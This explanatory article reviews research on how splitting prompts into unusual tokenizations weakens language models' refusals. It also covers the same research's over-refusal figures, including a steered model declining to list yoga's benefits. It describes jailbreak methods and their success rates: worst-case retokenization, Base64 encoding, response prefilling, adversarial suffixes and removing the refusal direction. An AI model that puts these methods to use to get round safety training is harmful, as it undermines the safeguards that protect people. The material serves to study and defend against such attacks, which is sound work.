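Wolf and colleagues also used the older tokenizations to test whether how strongly OLMo-2 favoured refusing a request in its canonical tokenization predicted the outcome in the worst case. Given one request that failed and one that didn't, this measure ranked them correctly 48.5% of the time, which is about chance. If this holds up in the corrected evaluation, developers can't use a standard safety test to find the requests most at risk.

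### Which models, languages and requests have researchers tested?

Together, the two studies cover five open models with one to seven billion parameters. No published study appears to test refusal under retokenization on larger models or on any model released in 2026. Other work on retokenization measures different abilities. For example, Jain and colleagues tested programming, mathematics and general knowledge.

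It is hard to predict how larger models would do. They tend to understand unusual splits better, which might help them recognise and refuse a harmful request, but can also make their help more useful if they don't refuse. The distance curves are weak evidence for the second possibility. Scores seemed to keep rising only for the largest of the three models, but the models also came from different developers and had different training.

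General safety rankings don't show whether newer models refuse retokenized prompts either. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a large comparison of recent open models, ranks Gemma 3 among the three safest families, along with OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. Yet gemma-3-4b, a small Gemma 3 model, gave unsafe responses to 38.5% of worst-case prompts. The comparison also found that resistance to one kind of attack is a poor predictor of resistance to another. Adding text to the end of a prompt raised attack success by only 2.8% to 5.0% in recent models with good safety training, while supplying the beginning of the model's response raised it by 34.6% to 41.4%. Newer models would need to be tested directly with retokenized prompts.

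The evidence is also almost entirely in English. Ghosh and Jyothi tested other languages but measured only task performance, which fell more in many of them than in English. Refusal might weaken more in those languages too, but a model that barely understands a request may be unable to give harmful help.

Research on Somali shows that refusal is hard to predict from tokenization alone. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compared how open models responded to 100 harmful prompts in English and 100 in Somali, all in their canonical tokenizations. Models that reliably refused in English often gave no clear refusal in Somali. Gemma-2-9B, whose tokenizer split the Somali text the least, refused most often, but Aya-23-8B refused least often even though its tokenizer split the text second least. Some of the unclear responses came from models that wrote poor Somali. The text differs between the two languages,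 so these results can't show what retokenization would do to a Somali request.

Most of the requests in these studies are plainly harmful, and a well-trained model should recognise them easily. Researchers have not yet shown how retokenization affects borderline requests, where the right response depends on context or the user's purpose. Wolf and colleagues ran their tests without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company usually gives its chatbot. Such instructions might make refusal more robust.

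Geh and colleagues tested one other kind of harmful behaviour, printing offensive phrases. They took ordinary requests, such as asking for an apple pie recipe, and added an instruction to print an offensive phrase. They changed only the instruction's tokenization and kept the canonical one for the request. Across 440 combinations of request, instruction and phrase, models followed the instruction more often with a worst-case tokenization than with the canonical one. The researchers counted a success when the exact phrase appeared in a response that contained no typical refusal words. This misses responses that censored or misspelled the phrase, so the true rates are uncertain.

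Very little is known about whether an unusual split also makes models refuse harmless requests. Wolf and colleagues measured over-refusal with canonical tokenization and found that the original OLMo-2 refused 6.5% of the safe XSTest prompts. Benchmark scores under retokenization don't answer the question, because school science and arithmetic questions rarely resemble requests a model has learned to refuse.

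## Why does refusal fail where understanding survives?

The main explanation is that a model learns to refuse from far less varied text than it learns language from, so it can understand some requests that it hasn't learned to refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls this mismatched generalization. If reading a harmful request takes an ability that the model gained in pretraining but that never came up in safety training, the model may answer as if the request were harmless.

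Base64, a standard encoding that turns "Hello" into "SGVsbG8=", is one example. Large models learn to read it in pretraining, but safety training probably includes few Base64 requests, if any. Wei and colleagues tested 32 harmful requests in both Base64 and plain English. GPT-4 answered 34% of them in Base64 and 3% in English, while Claude v1.3 answered 38% in Base64 and none in English. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model, answered only 3% in Base64, mainly because it couldn't read the encoding.

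Wei and colleagues argue that larger models won't fix the problem by themselves, because safety training has to grow to cover each new ability. Their evidence is indirect, since outsiders can't inspect how companies train proprietary models. The test also changed two things at once, by putting the request in Base64 and asking for the answer in Base64. When only the request was in Base64, GPT-4 answered 9% of the requests and Claude answered none.

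### Why safety training might miss other tokenizations

Geh and colleagues apply the same reasoning to tokenization. Safety training shifts probability from harmful responses to harmless ones for prompts in their canonical tokenization. They argue that pretraining is large enough for the model to also learn what a text means in many of its other tokenizations. Safety training uses comparatively little data, so its effect may not extend to those tokenizations. They therefore suggest building safety into pretraining.

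Pretraining and safety training both normally use only canonical tokens, so neither usually includes unusual splits. But pretraining gives the model constant practice at working out meaning from the fragments of rare words, while safety training gives it much less practice at refusing based on fragments. A model could fit the safety examples equally well by learning to refuse requests with a harmful meaning or by learning to refuse when it receives particular canonical tokens. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) makes the similar point that, with limited data, safety training tends to overfit to the patterns in that data.

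Geh and colleagues offer their account as a hypothesis and didn't test it, for example by comparing models with different amounts of safety training. Varied tokenizations may also matter more than more safety training, since Wolf and colleagues got refusal to carry over much better with a short round of fine-tuning on prompts tokenized in many ways.

Retokenization tests mismatched generalization more cleanly than Base64 does because it leaves the text, and therefore the right response, unchanged. Encoding, translating or misspelling a request changes its text, so a model might respond differently for a good reason, such as an ambiguous translation. Many other jailbreaks add instructions to the prompt, which introduces a separate problem that Wei and colleagues call competing objectives, where the model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse harmful requests.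 Retokenization adds no instructions, so any change in behaviour must come from how the model processes the tokens.

Refusal might fail, though, simply because the model doesn't understand the request, since models understand retokenized text somewhat less well. To find out whether refusal fails even when the model understands, researchers have to measure refusal and understanding on the same prompts.

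### Reading the refusal signal inside a model

Wolf and colleagues did this with probes, simple classifiers that take a model's hidden state and predict something about the prompt. Their refusal probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

The weights w and the constant b come from training on canonical harmful and harmless prompts. The probe uses the hidden state in the last layer of OLMo-2-7B at the last token of the prompt. This token belongs to the chat template, so splitting the request differently changes its hidden state but not the token itself.

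A topic probe uses the same hidden state to assign each harmful prompt to one of six topics, such as fraud or misinformation. It gives a rough idea of whether the model still represents what the request is about. Wolf and colleagues trained both probes on canonical prompts, then applied them unchanged to 63 held-out harmful prompts. The table shows how often each probe was right.

| Tokenization | Refusal probe | Topic probe |
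|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random, same depth as worst case | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Worst case | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Comparing canonical and random tokenizations shows the effect of splitting without any search. The refusal probe detected every harmful prompt under canonical tokenization but missed about 40% of them under random splits. The topic probe also lost nearly half of its lead over always guessing the most common topic, which would be right 35% of the time. Understanding therefore survives only in part, and the random splits alone don't show that refusal is much more fragile than understanding.

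The random and worst-case tokenizations have the same depth, so the difference between them shows the effect of the search. The refusal probe's accuracy was another 29 points lower on the worst-case tokenizations, while the topic probe's hardly changed. The search had evidently found splits that weaken the refusal signal without further damaging the topic signal. Wolf and colleagues point out that this is expected, because the search looks for splits that make the model answer, and a model can't fluently answer a request it no longer understands. The result shows that refusal can fail while the model still understands the request, but splits that separate the two so clearly may be uncommon.

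The topic probe's two scores on split text differ by a single prompt, but with only 63 prompts, a real difference of ten points could easily go undetected. Topic is also only a rough measure of understanding, since a question about preventing fraud has the same topic as a request for help committing it. The accuracies cover only harmful prompts, so they don't show whether the refusal probe tends to label any oddly split prompt harmless.

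The probe also predicts the model's behaviour imperfectly. It labelled 68% of the worst-case prompts harmless, but the model gave unsafe responses to only 40% of the full set of 200 requests. Some of the other responses may have been off topic or incoherent, and the model may sometimes refuse even when the probe detects no refusal signal.

Wolf and colleagues also tried the reverse, searching for tokenizations that would mislead the topic probe. They succeeded on 36 of the 49 prompts that the probe had classified correctly, while the refusal probe still labelled 57 of all 63 prompts harmful. It seems that either signal can fail while the other survives. But these tokenizations were shallower than the ones aimed at getting an answer, with a length ratio of 1.78 compared with 2.69, which may partly explain why the refusal signal held up. This experiment also predates the corrected evaluation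 that produced the figures in the table, and Wolf and colleagues haven't repeated it.

### Is the signal missing, or has it moved?

A probe can detect a signal only in the part of the hidden state it learned to use. Suppose a hidden state had two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The probe would learn to use the first number and ignore the second. If retokenizing a harmful prompt changed (5, 2) to (1, 2), the signal would be gone. If it changed (5, 2) to (1, 6), the second number would still distinguish the prompt from harmless ones, but the probe would not detect it. Researchers describe this second case as a rotation of the signal.

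To rule out a rotation, Wolf and colleagues refitted the probe. The new probe scored 39.7% on worst-case tokenizations, the same as the old one, and they concluded that the signal was absent rather than rotated. (Both scores come from the tokenizations found before the correction, so they differ from the 31.7% in the table.) However, they trained the new probe on the same model's hidden states for the same canonical prompts, so it was bound to agree with the old one. A better test would be to train a probe on retokenized prompts and check whether it finds the signal elsewhere.

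Better support for their conclusion comes from changing the hidden states directly. This relies on a method from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They averaged a model's hidden states over harmful prompts, did the same for harmless prompts, and subtracted:

r = mean of h over harmful prompts − mean of h over harmless prompts

The result r is called the refusal direction. In the two-number example, it is (5, 2) − (1, 2) = (4, 0). Arditi and colleagues tested it in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing this component from the models' hidden states made them refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. One model declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

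Refusal probably involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals of tasks the model can't do, and found a different direction for each. But adding any of these directions had much the same effect on behaviour, so a single direction can still be used to test whether a model is able to refuse.

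Wolf and colleagues reran the 80 worst-case tokenizations that had produced unsafe responses from OLMo-2, this time adding the refusal direction at the strength it usually has in canonical harmful prompts. The model refused 63 of the 80 requests and gave unsafe responses to four. When they added a random direction of the same size instead, the model refused none and gave unsafe responses to 74.

The model can evidently still refuse an oddly split request when the refusal signal is strong enough, but the split request doesn't produce enough of that signal. The refusal direction came from prompts tokenized in the standard way, so the model still responds to the signal in its original place. Even if a better probe found traces of the signal elsewhere, they weren't enough to make the model refuse.

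The intervention is blunt, though. In control tests on the older tokenizations, doubling the strength made the model refuse every request, and halving it reduced refusals to 15%. At normal strength, adding the direction made the model refuse 55% of harmless prompts. It seems to trigger refusal more than it helps the model recognise harm. The experiment therefore shows that the failure occurs before the model acts on the signal, but not why the signal is weak.

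### Refusal depends on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation based on the response instead of the prompt. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens a model writes, which they call shallow safety alignment. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

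Those openings account for much of the effect of safety training. The base version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues started its responses with a refusal phrase, the rate dropped to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had already learned from ordinary text how to continue a refusal, so safety training could make it look safe just by teaching it to start one.

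Qi and colleagues also compared the base and chat models' next-token probabilities at each position in a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that, so once a harmful answer has begun, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

This helps explain why a weak signal at the end of the prompt matters so much. The model chooses its opening words from that position, and if those words aren't a refusal, little in its training leads it to stop later. Zheng and colleagues suggested that writing in canonical tokens helps the model recover the meaning of an oddly split request. Even if they are right, the model would often recover the meaning too late to refuse.

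Shallow alignment doesn't explain why splitting the request differently changes the opening words of the response, and Qi and colleagues didn't test retokenization. Their account is compatible with mismatched generalization. In the combined explanation, refusal covers too few kinds of input, and the model has little chance to correct itself once it has started to answer.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

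A model might fail to refuse a harmful request because it no longer recognises the harm, or because it recognises the harm but doesn't act on it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that recognising harm and refusing are distinct inside the model. Hidden states at the last token of the user's request clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last token of the chat template clustered by whether the model went on to refuse.

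To check that the two signals do different things, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether harmless requests could cause harm. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", while adding a separate harmfulness direction, taken from the last token of the request, changed it to "Certainly". The researchers also found that some ways of getting past safety training weaken the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

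An online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* explains that the researchers chose these two positions after noticing that models refuse far less often when the closing part of the chat template is missing. This fits the correction by Wolf and colleagues, who measured a lower rate of unsafe responses after restoring the missing parts of OLMo-2's template.

Wolf and colleagues placed their refusal probe at the last template token, where Zhao and colleagues found that refusal is encoded rather than harmfulness. The probe's low accuracy could therefore mean either that OLMo-2 doesn't detect the harm in a retokenized request or that it detects the harm and still doesn't refuse. Other attacks don't settle which explanation is right because, according to *HARC* (2026), some suppress the harmfulness direction and others suppress the refusal direction, in both cases before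 the model has written anything.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models' recognition of harmfulness is more robust across varied inputs than their refusals are. If this extends to retokenization, OLMo-2 may often still recognise that a retokenized request is harmful. A probe at the last token of the request could test this, but retokenization may change that token, so a probe trained on canonically tokenized text might fail even if the model had recognised the harm.

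### Is it just distance from the training data?

A simpler explanation is that unusual input disrupts everything a model does, and refusal is easily disrupted. Random splits and typos both made OLMo-2 less likely to refuse, although neither was chosen to target refusal. Typos and odd splits would also have similar effects if models treat odd splits as misspellings.

To measure the disturbance, Wolf and colleagues compared the hidden state for a retokenized prompt, h(t), with the one for its canonical version, h(c):

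distance = ‖h(t) − h(c)‖² / ‖h(c)‖²

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the distance is zero if the two states are identical. The table gives averages for OLMo-2 at the end of the prompt for two layers. The refusal direction came from layer 16, and the probes were applied at the last layer.

| Prompts and tokenization | Layer 16 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, random | 0.32 | 0.35 |
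| Harmful, random | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Harmful, worst case | 0.69 | 0.58 |

In layer 16, worst-case tokenizations moved the hidden state hardly any further than random ones. Random tokenizations moved it about twice as far for harmful prompts as for harmless ones. One possible reason is that harmful prompts normally produce a refusal signal that retokenizing can weaken, while harmless prompts produce little of that signal. The two sets of prompts also differ in other ways, such as subject and wording, which could account for some of the gap.

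In the older results, prompts whose hidden states had moved further were more likely to get an unsafe response, but no single distance marked the point where refusal broke down. At some moderate distances, the original OLMo-2 failed less often than versions with further training. In one training experiment, Wolf and colleagues brought the hidden states of retokenized harmful prompts much closer to the canonical ones without making the refusal signal any more reliable under worst-case splits. The direction a hidden state moves seems to matter as well as the distance.

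### Which requests fail?

As noted earlier, how firmly a model refused the canonical prompt predicted failures no better than guessing. This suggests that splitting doesn't simply wear away a safety margin, because then the most firmly refused requests should be the hardest to get past the model. Wolf and colleagues tested other predictors the same way, and the table compares them by AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 50%.

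| Predictor | Correct rankings |
|---|---|
| How strongly the model favours refusing the canonical prompt | 48.5% |
| How confidently the refusal probe labels the canonical prompt harmful | 50.7% to 53.2% |
| How sensitive the prompt is to single splits | 62% to 64% |
| The refusal probe's result on the worst-case tokenization | 85% |

The last predictor supports the idea that failures come with a weak refusal signal, but it can't predict failures in advance because it requires the tokenization that the search finds. Sensitivity to single splits improves prediction a little, but adds almost nothing once the probe's result on the worst-case tokenization is known. All of these figures predate the correction.

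Mismatched generalization is compatible with this pattern. A model's behaviour on canonical prompts shows how well it learned the cases that safety training covered, but gives little evidence of how it behaves on other inputs. The theory predicts that failures will be more common on inputs unlike the safety data, but not which requests will fail.

Refusal may fail partly by chance. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 150 models with one billion parameters each. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, varying only the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. They then safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders. From every resulting model, they sampled 20 responses to each of 3,212 harmful prompts worded to get past safety training.

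Two models from the same pretraining run failed on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984 between their failure rates on individual prompts. The correlation was 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data, and only slightly lower, at 0.779, when the data also differed. Many prompts were hard or easy for all the models, but much of the remaining variation came from the individual run. The choice of data affected how often a model failed more than which prompts it failed on, and accounted for about half of the differences in overall failure rate.

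These prompts changed the text, so the results may not carry over to retokenization. If they do, a list of requests that fail on one model would only partly predict which requests fail on another, even if a developer trained both on the same data in the same way. Reusing the seed wouldn't help much. When Chang and colleagues reran one of the pretraining runs with its original seed on their own hardware, the new model's failures matched the original's barely better than those of a model trained with a different seed.

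## Can the problem be avoided by re-encoding every input?

A company can avoid the problem wherever it controls how text reaches its model. It can accept only text, which its own tokenizer splits in the canonical way. If it also accepts token IDs, it can decode them to text and encode that text again before running the model. With Llama 3's tokenizer, for example, this turns [peng, uin] into [p, enguin]. Decoding and re-encoding take very little computation compared with running the model.

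Re-encoding can't protect a model that people run on their own computers, because they can leave the step out. It also doesn't make refusal more robust. For example, typos weakened OLMo-2's refusals, and re-encoding wouldn't help because the misspelled text already had its canonical tokenization.

### Do duplicate tokens defeat re-encoding?

Geh and colleagues object that re-encoding solves the problem completely only if the tokenizer is bijective, meaning that texts and token sequences correspond one to one. Real tokenizers don't meet this condition. In Gemma 2, the token IDs 330 and 235317 both decode to the letter q. Geh and colleagues counted 8,381 pairs of tokens in Gemma 2 that decode to the same string, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3.

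These duplicates don't stop re-encoding from working, however. Every tokenization t of a text x decodes to x, so

encode(decode(t)) = encode(x)

Decoding a token sequence and re-encoding the text produces the canonical tokenization, which depends only on the text. For example, token IDs 330 and 235317 both decode to "q", so re-encoding produces the same ID whichever one a person sends. This only requires decoding and encoding to be deterministic. If the tokenizer were bijective, there would be no non-canonical tokenizations, and re-encoding would be unnecessary.

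Re-encoding for safety is meant to discard the sender's choice of tokens. But Geh and colleagues note that some users need to control the tokens for fine-tuning or for computing embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent texts in search systems.

Most of the pairs may not be real duplicates anyway. UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, uses two bytes for "é" and three for most Chinese characters, and a token can contain just part of a character. Such a fragment isn't valid text by itself, so software usually displays it as the replacement symbol �. Two fragments with different bytes then look identical but aren't interchangeable. For instance, "é" and "è" have the same first byte but different second bytes, which both usually appear as � when decoded alone.

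A fairly small number of fragments could account for nearly all the pairs, because n tokens that decode to the same string form n(n − 1)/2 pairs:

| Model | Pairs counted | Size of one group that would nearly explain them | Pairs in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 8,381 | 129 | 8,256 |
| OLMo 2 | 121,995 | 494 | 121,771 |
| Llama 3 | 309,862 | 787 | 309,291 |

It is hard to think of an ordinary string that would have hundreds of tokens, so fragments are the most likely explanation. The number for Gemma 2 fits especially well, because 128 of the 256 possible bytes never form a character alone in UTF-8. A vocabulary with a token for each of those bytes and one for the replacement symbol would have a group of exactly 129. This is only an inference from the totals, because Geh and colleagues don't break down their counts.

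Re-encoding can fail to restore the original text if a token sequence stops partway through a character, because decoding replaces the incomplete character with � and re-encoding then produces the tokens for that symbol. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, excluded such cases when they re-encoded text written by models. They also excluded responses that used ordinary tokens to spell out the name of a special token, since an encoder may convert that spelling into the special token itself. A service that re-encodes user input would need to prevent this conversion, or users could insert the markers that separate messages. Some tokenizers also change spaces when decoding, so Dong and Qin turned this feature off when checking that two tokenizations matched.

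### Which services accept token IDs?

Companies that host models usually accept only text, often as chat messages, according to *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolbox for testing how well models resist attacks. Users of these services therefore can't choose how their text is split into tokens.

OpenAI has offered an exception. Its *Create completion* reference page allows a prompt to be an array of tokens and names three older models, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, davinci-002 and babbage-002. OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled all three to shut down on September 28, 2026, and a later list from OpenAI no longer includes them among upcoming shutdowns, so they have presumably been shut down. OpenAI had already labelled this interface "legacy" in *GPT-4 API general availability* and said it had no plans to release new models publicly through it. Its embeddings interface also accepts tokens,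 according to *Create embeddings*, but it returns numbers instead of written answers, so refusal doesn't apply.

Software for running open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, commonly accepts token IDs as input. The documentation for vLLM, which serves models to many users, describes a request type that takes a list of token IDs. People often use llama.cpp to run models on their own machines, and its server accepts prompts made of text, token IDs or a mixture of the two, according to documentation on Mintlify.

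A company that hosts a model with this software can re-encode each request or block token input. Someone who runs the model privately can enter any tokens they like, but retokenization gives them little because they already have more direct ways to stop the model refusing, such as removing the refusal direction from its hidden states. The bigger concern is a company that hosts an open-weight model and passes its customers' token IDs to the model without checking them.

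### Testing only what text can produce

A safety test should use the same kind of input as the service it is meant to represent. In the tests of OLMo-2 on random splits, the researchers supplied the prompts as token IDs. A text-only service would turn each prompt back into its canonical tokenization, and the prompts got no unsafe responses in that form.

The same issue affects tests of adversarial suffixes, which are strings added to the end of a harmful request to make a model answer it. Some searches for these suffixes work directly with token IDs and can find sequences that no text would encode to. Earlier toolboxes tried to exclude these sequences by decoding and re-encoding the suffix alone, but this misses tokens that merge across the boundary between the suffix and the rest of the prompt. In the toy vocabulary from the first section, [cat] and [s] are each unchanged when re-encoded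 separately, but together they spell "cats", which encodes to the single token [cats].

*AdversariaLLM* avoids this by encoding the whole conversation at once, including the chat template. In 3,000 runs of one attack, which produced 750,000 candidate prompts, this check caught 2% more token sequences that are impossible to produce from text than existing checks did, and the difference affected 94% of the runs. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that passed the existing checks were impossible.

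Better checks can make a model look less safe. Together with other corrections, such as fixing misplaced spaces and end-of-turn tokens, they raised the attack's measured success by up to 28% on some models. Mistakes in handling tokens can evidently hide real weaknesses as well as produce false ones.

### Unusual splits without an attacker

Non-canonical sequences can also arise in ordinary use, for example when a prompt stops in the middle of a token. *SuperBPE* (2025) illustrates this with a vocabulary of just A, B and AB. The tokenizer merges every A followed by B into AB, so the token B never follows the token A in the training data. The model therefore learns that B can't come next when a prompt ends in A.

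Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this the partial token problem in their paper *Are you going to finish that?* When they gave a small Llama model the text "natural language processin", it assigned the letter g a probability of only 0.002. The tokenizer normally encodes "processing" as one token, so seeing shorter pieces leads the model to predict some other word. Re-encoding the prompt doesn't help because the prompt is already canonical, and the sequence becomes non-canonical only when the continuation is added.

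English prompts rarely have this problem if they end with a complete word, because tokens don't continue past a space into the next word. Chinese has no spaces between words, and Xu and colleagues found that 14% to 25% of word boundaries fell inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. In code, punctuation often merges into longer tokens. For six of the seven tokenizers they tested, more than half of the boundaries after punctuation marks fell inside a token.

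To measure the effect, researchers asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied the first part of the repetition. When that part ended at a token boundary, Qwen3-32B continued correctly in 93.9% of the Chinese examples. When it ended with a complete word but in the middle of a token, the model continued correctly in 15.4%. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, perhaps because they have learned more thoroughly how the tokenizer usually splits text. A method called ByteSampler, which considers every valid token sequence that could cover the prompt, raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy to 100% in Chinese, German and code.

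This problem probably has little to do with refusal in chatbots. It concerns the text a model writes next, whereas the refusal experiments changed the model's input. In a chat, special tokens also separate the user's message from the reply, so no ordinary token would normally span the two.

Models sometimes produce non-canonical sequences too, such as [T, he] for "The" when the tokenizer has a single token for the word. To measure how often this happens, Dong and Qin sampled 2,048 responses from each of four models in three settings, one with addition problems and two with school maths problems. They decoded and re-encoded every response. On the maths problems, 4.1% to 5.2% of the responses from Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, had different tokens afterwards. For the other models, and for Qwen2.5-0.5B on addition, the share was at most 0.39%.

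Even where many responses changed, at most 0.08% of the sampled tokens did. In 201 of the 274 places where the sequences differed, the model had written separate tokens that the tokenizer would have merged. If a chatbot's software keeps these tokens for the next turn, the model reads a slightly non-canonical conversation. Dong and Qin didn't test refusal, but an effect like the one in the earlier experiments seems unlikely, because those experiments broke the user's request into many small pieces, while these differences are rare and occur in the model's own replies.

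### Why reinforcement learning needs the original tokens

In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the software stores only the text and re-encodes it for training, it may adjust the probabilities of tokens that the model never chose. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes this mismatch, and *T1* (2026) defines it as what happens when decoding and re-encoding do not return the original tokens. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* therefore recommends that developers "never re-encode tokens you've decoded", which is the opposite of re-encoding every input for safety.

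To measure how much a mismatch can affect training, Dong and Qin computed a training update for Qwen2.5-0.5B on a batch of its own responses, then computed it again after splitting about 4% of the tokens. The difference between the two updates was 0.556 times the difference between updates on two different batches. However, 4% is about fifty times the highest rate they found when re-encoding real responses.

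They also trained 18 pairs of models on school maths problems, with one model in each pair trained on the original tokens and the other with a tenth of the tokens split. The model trained on the original tokens was more accurate in 14 pairs. Its average advantage was 1.6 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −1.2 to 3.8, so the true average could be zero.

The two rules are compatible because they can apply to different parts of a conversation. *ProRL Agent* (2026), a system for training models that work over many turns, keeps the token IDs of the model's earlier messages and tokenizes only the new messages. A chatbot service could similarly re-encode users' messages and keep the model's original token IDs. The service would have to store those IDs itself, because a user who could supply them could also present a retokenized request as an earlier reply from the model.

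### Splitting prompts at random as a defence

Researchers tried retokenization as a defence before they studied it as an attack. Wolf and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by a different Jain and colleagues, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, which tested the defence against adversarial suffixes. It splits each prompt into tokens using BPE-dropout, which makes the tokenizer skip some merges at random.

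Random splitting can disrupt an attack suffix, which is often tuned to particular tokens, by replacing many of those tokens with smaller pieces. But it also splits the harmful request, and safety training normally covers only the canonical tokenization of that request. The defence can therefore weaken both the attack and the model's refusal, and the result depends on which it weakens more.

A plain harmful request has no suffix to disrupt, so splitting it doesn't help and may make the model answer, as it sometimes did with OLMo-2. Splitting also worsens answers to harmless requests, because models understand randomly split text less reliably. Splitting fewer tokens should reduce both problems, but it leaves more of any suffix intact.

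Canonical re-encoding has neither drawback, but it only disrupts suffixes that depend on a token sequence the tokenizer would never produce from text. A suffix that someone can type as ordinary text already has its canonical tokenization, so re-encoding leaves it unchanged. Random splitting disrupts both kinds, and it would be a safer defence if the model had also learned to refuse randomly split requests.

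## What do studies of randomized tokenization show about robustness?

Models become much less sensitive to unusual splits when their training includes them, although worst-case tokenizations still cause many failures. Researchers have trained models on randomly split text since 2018, at first to improve machine translation rather than safety. Each time a text comes up in training, the software draws a new tokenization for it, so the model sees the same words split in many ways. This is stochastic tokenization, which translation researchers called subword regularization. (Regularization means any technique that keeps a model from relying too closely on the details of its training data.)

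### Three ways to split text at random

Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, introduced the idea along with a new kind of tokenizer, which estimates a probability p for every token in its vocabulary. It treats tokens as independent of one another, so the probability of a tokenization t is a simple product:

P(t) = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₖ)

Researchers call this a unigram model. The tokenizer normally picks the most probable tokenization, but during training it draws one at random, with a chance proportional to P(t)^α. The smoothing exponent α sets how strongly the draws favour probable tokenizations. If the model gives [cats] a probability of 0.36 and [cat, s] a probability of 0.04, then with α = 1 the tokenizer draws [cats] nine times as often as [cat, s]. With α = 0.5, the ratio is that of the square roots, 0.6 to 0.2, so it draws [cats] only three times as often. With α = 0, it draws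 every tokenization equally often.

Byte-pair encoding has no such probabilities, so *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) randomizes the merges instead. At each step, the tokenizer lists the merges it could apply, discards each with probability p, and applies the highest-ranked merge left. It stops when none are left. Setting p to 0 gives the canonical tokenization, and setting it to 1 splits the text into single characters. The usual setting is 0.1. In the paper's example, the word "unrelated", normally a single token, can become [un, rel, ated] or [u, n, relate, d].

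Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *StochasTok*, start from the canonical tokenization and break it up further:

1. Tokenize the text as usual.
2. Pick one of the current tokens at random.
3. If two vocabulary tokens together spell that token, replace it with such a pair, chosen at random. Otherwise leave it alone.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, by default once for every ten canonical tokens.

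With the toy vocabulary from the first section, this can turn [cats] into [cat, s] and then into [c, at, s]. StochasTok needs only the vocabulary, not the list of merges, so it works with any tokenizer. It also never produces a piece outside the vocabulary, as BPE-dropout occasionally does, so researchers can apply it to an already pretrained model.

### Translation, typos and spelling

Translation researchers measure quality with BLEU, which scores how closely a translation matches a human one from 0 to 100. Kudo's method raised scores by one to two points for most language pairs. The gains were usually larger on kinds of text missing from the training data. One English-to-German system improved from 15.6 to 25.8 on patents.

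Kudo also ran what now looks like an early test of retokenization. The system translated each sentence from its 64 most probable tokenizations and kept the translation with the best score. For Czech to English, this lowered BLEU from 28.8 to 25.8 when the model was trained on one tokenization per sentence, but only from 29.6 to 29.2 when it was trained on many. Kudo concluded that several tokenizations confuse a model that was not trained on them.

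BPE-dropout improved BLEU by up to 2.3 points over ordinary byte-pair encoding. To test robustness to misspellings, Provilkov and colleagues added, removed or replaced one character in about a tenth of the words. For German to English, BPE-dropout's advantage grew from 1.5 points on clean text to 2.3 on misspelled text, although they had not added misspellings to the training data.

More training data reduced the benefit of BPE-dropout for clean text but not for noisy text. With 16 million sentence pairs, it gained less than half a point on clean English-to-French translation but still gained 1.7 points on misspelled text. Training on a lot of canonically tokenized text apparently teaches a model to translate well without making it robust.

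Sims and colleagues wanted models to learn which letters their tokens contain. They pretrained a small 50-million-parameter model, then fine-tuned it on spelling questions in canonical tokens, such as which of four words ends in "ad". After pretraining with StochasTok, the model learned to answer almost perfectly, while the same model pretrained on canonical tokens never reached high accuracy. The benefit didn't require using StochasTok from the start, since a model with 30,000 steps of canonical pretraining caught up after another 2,000 steps with StochasTok.

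Their addition experiment bears more directly on robustness. They trained four models to add multi-digit numbers, each with a different tokenization method, and tested every model with all four methods. The model trained on single digits was almost perfect on single digits and almost always wrong with the other three methods. The StochasTok model was almost perfect with all four methods, three of which it had not trained on. A model can therefore master a task in one tokenization and be unable to do it when the same text is tokenized differently.

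Sims and colleagues also asked two models to continue the phrase "The chef sighed and put the", split into tokens in six ways. The StochasTok model wrote "dish on the table" for five of them. The conventionally trained model began with "knife in his mouth" for the canonical tokenization and usually wrote something else for the other splits.

### Which tokenizations does the training cover?

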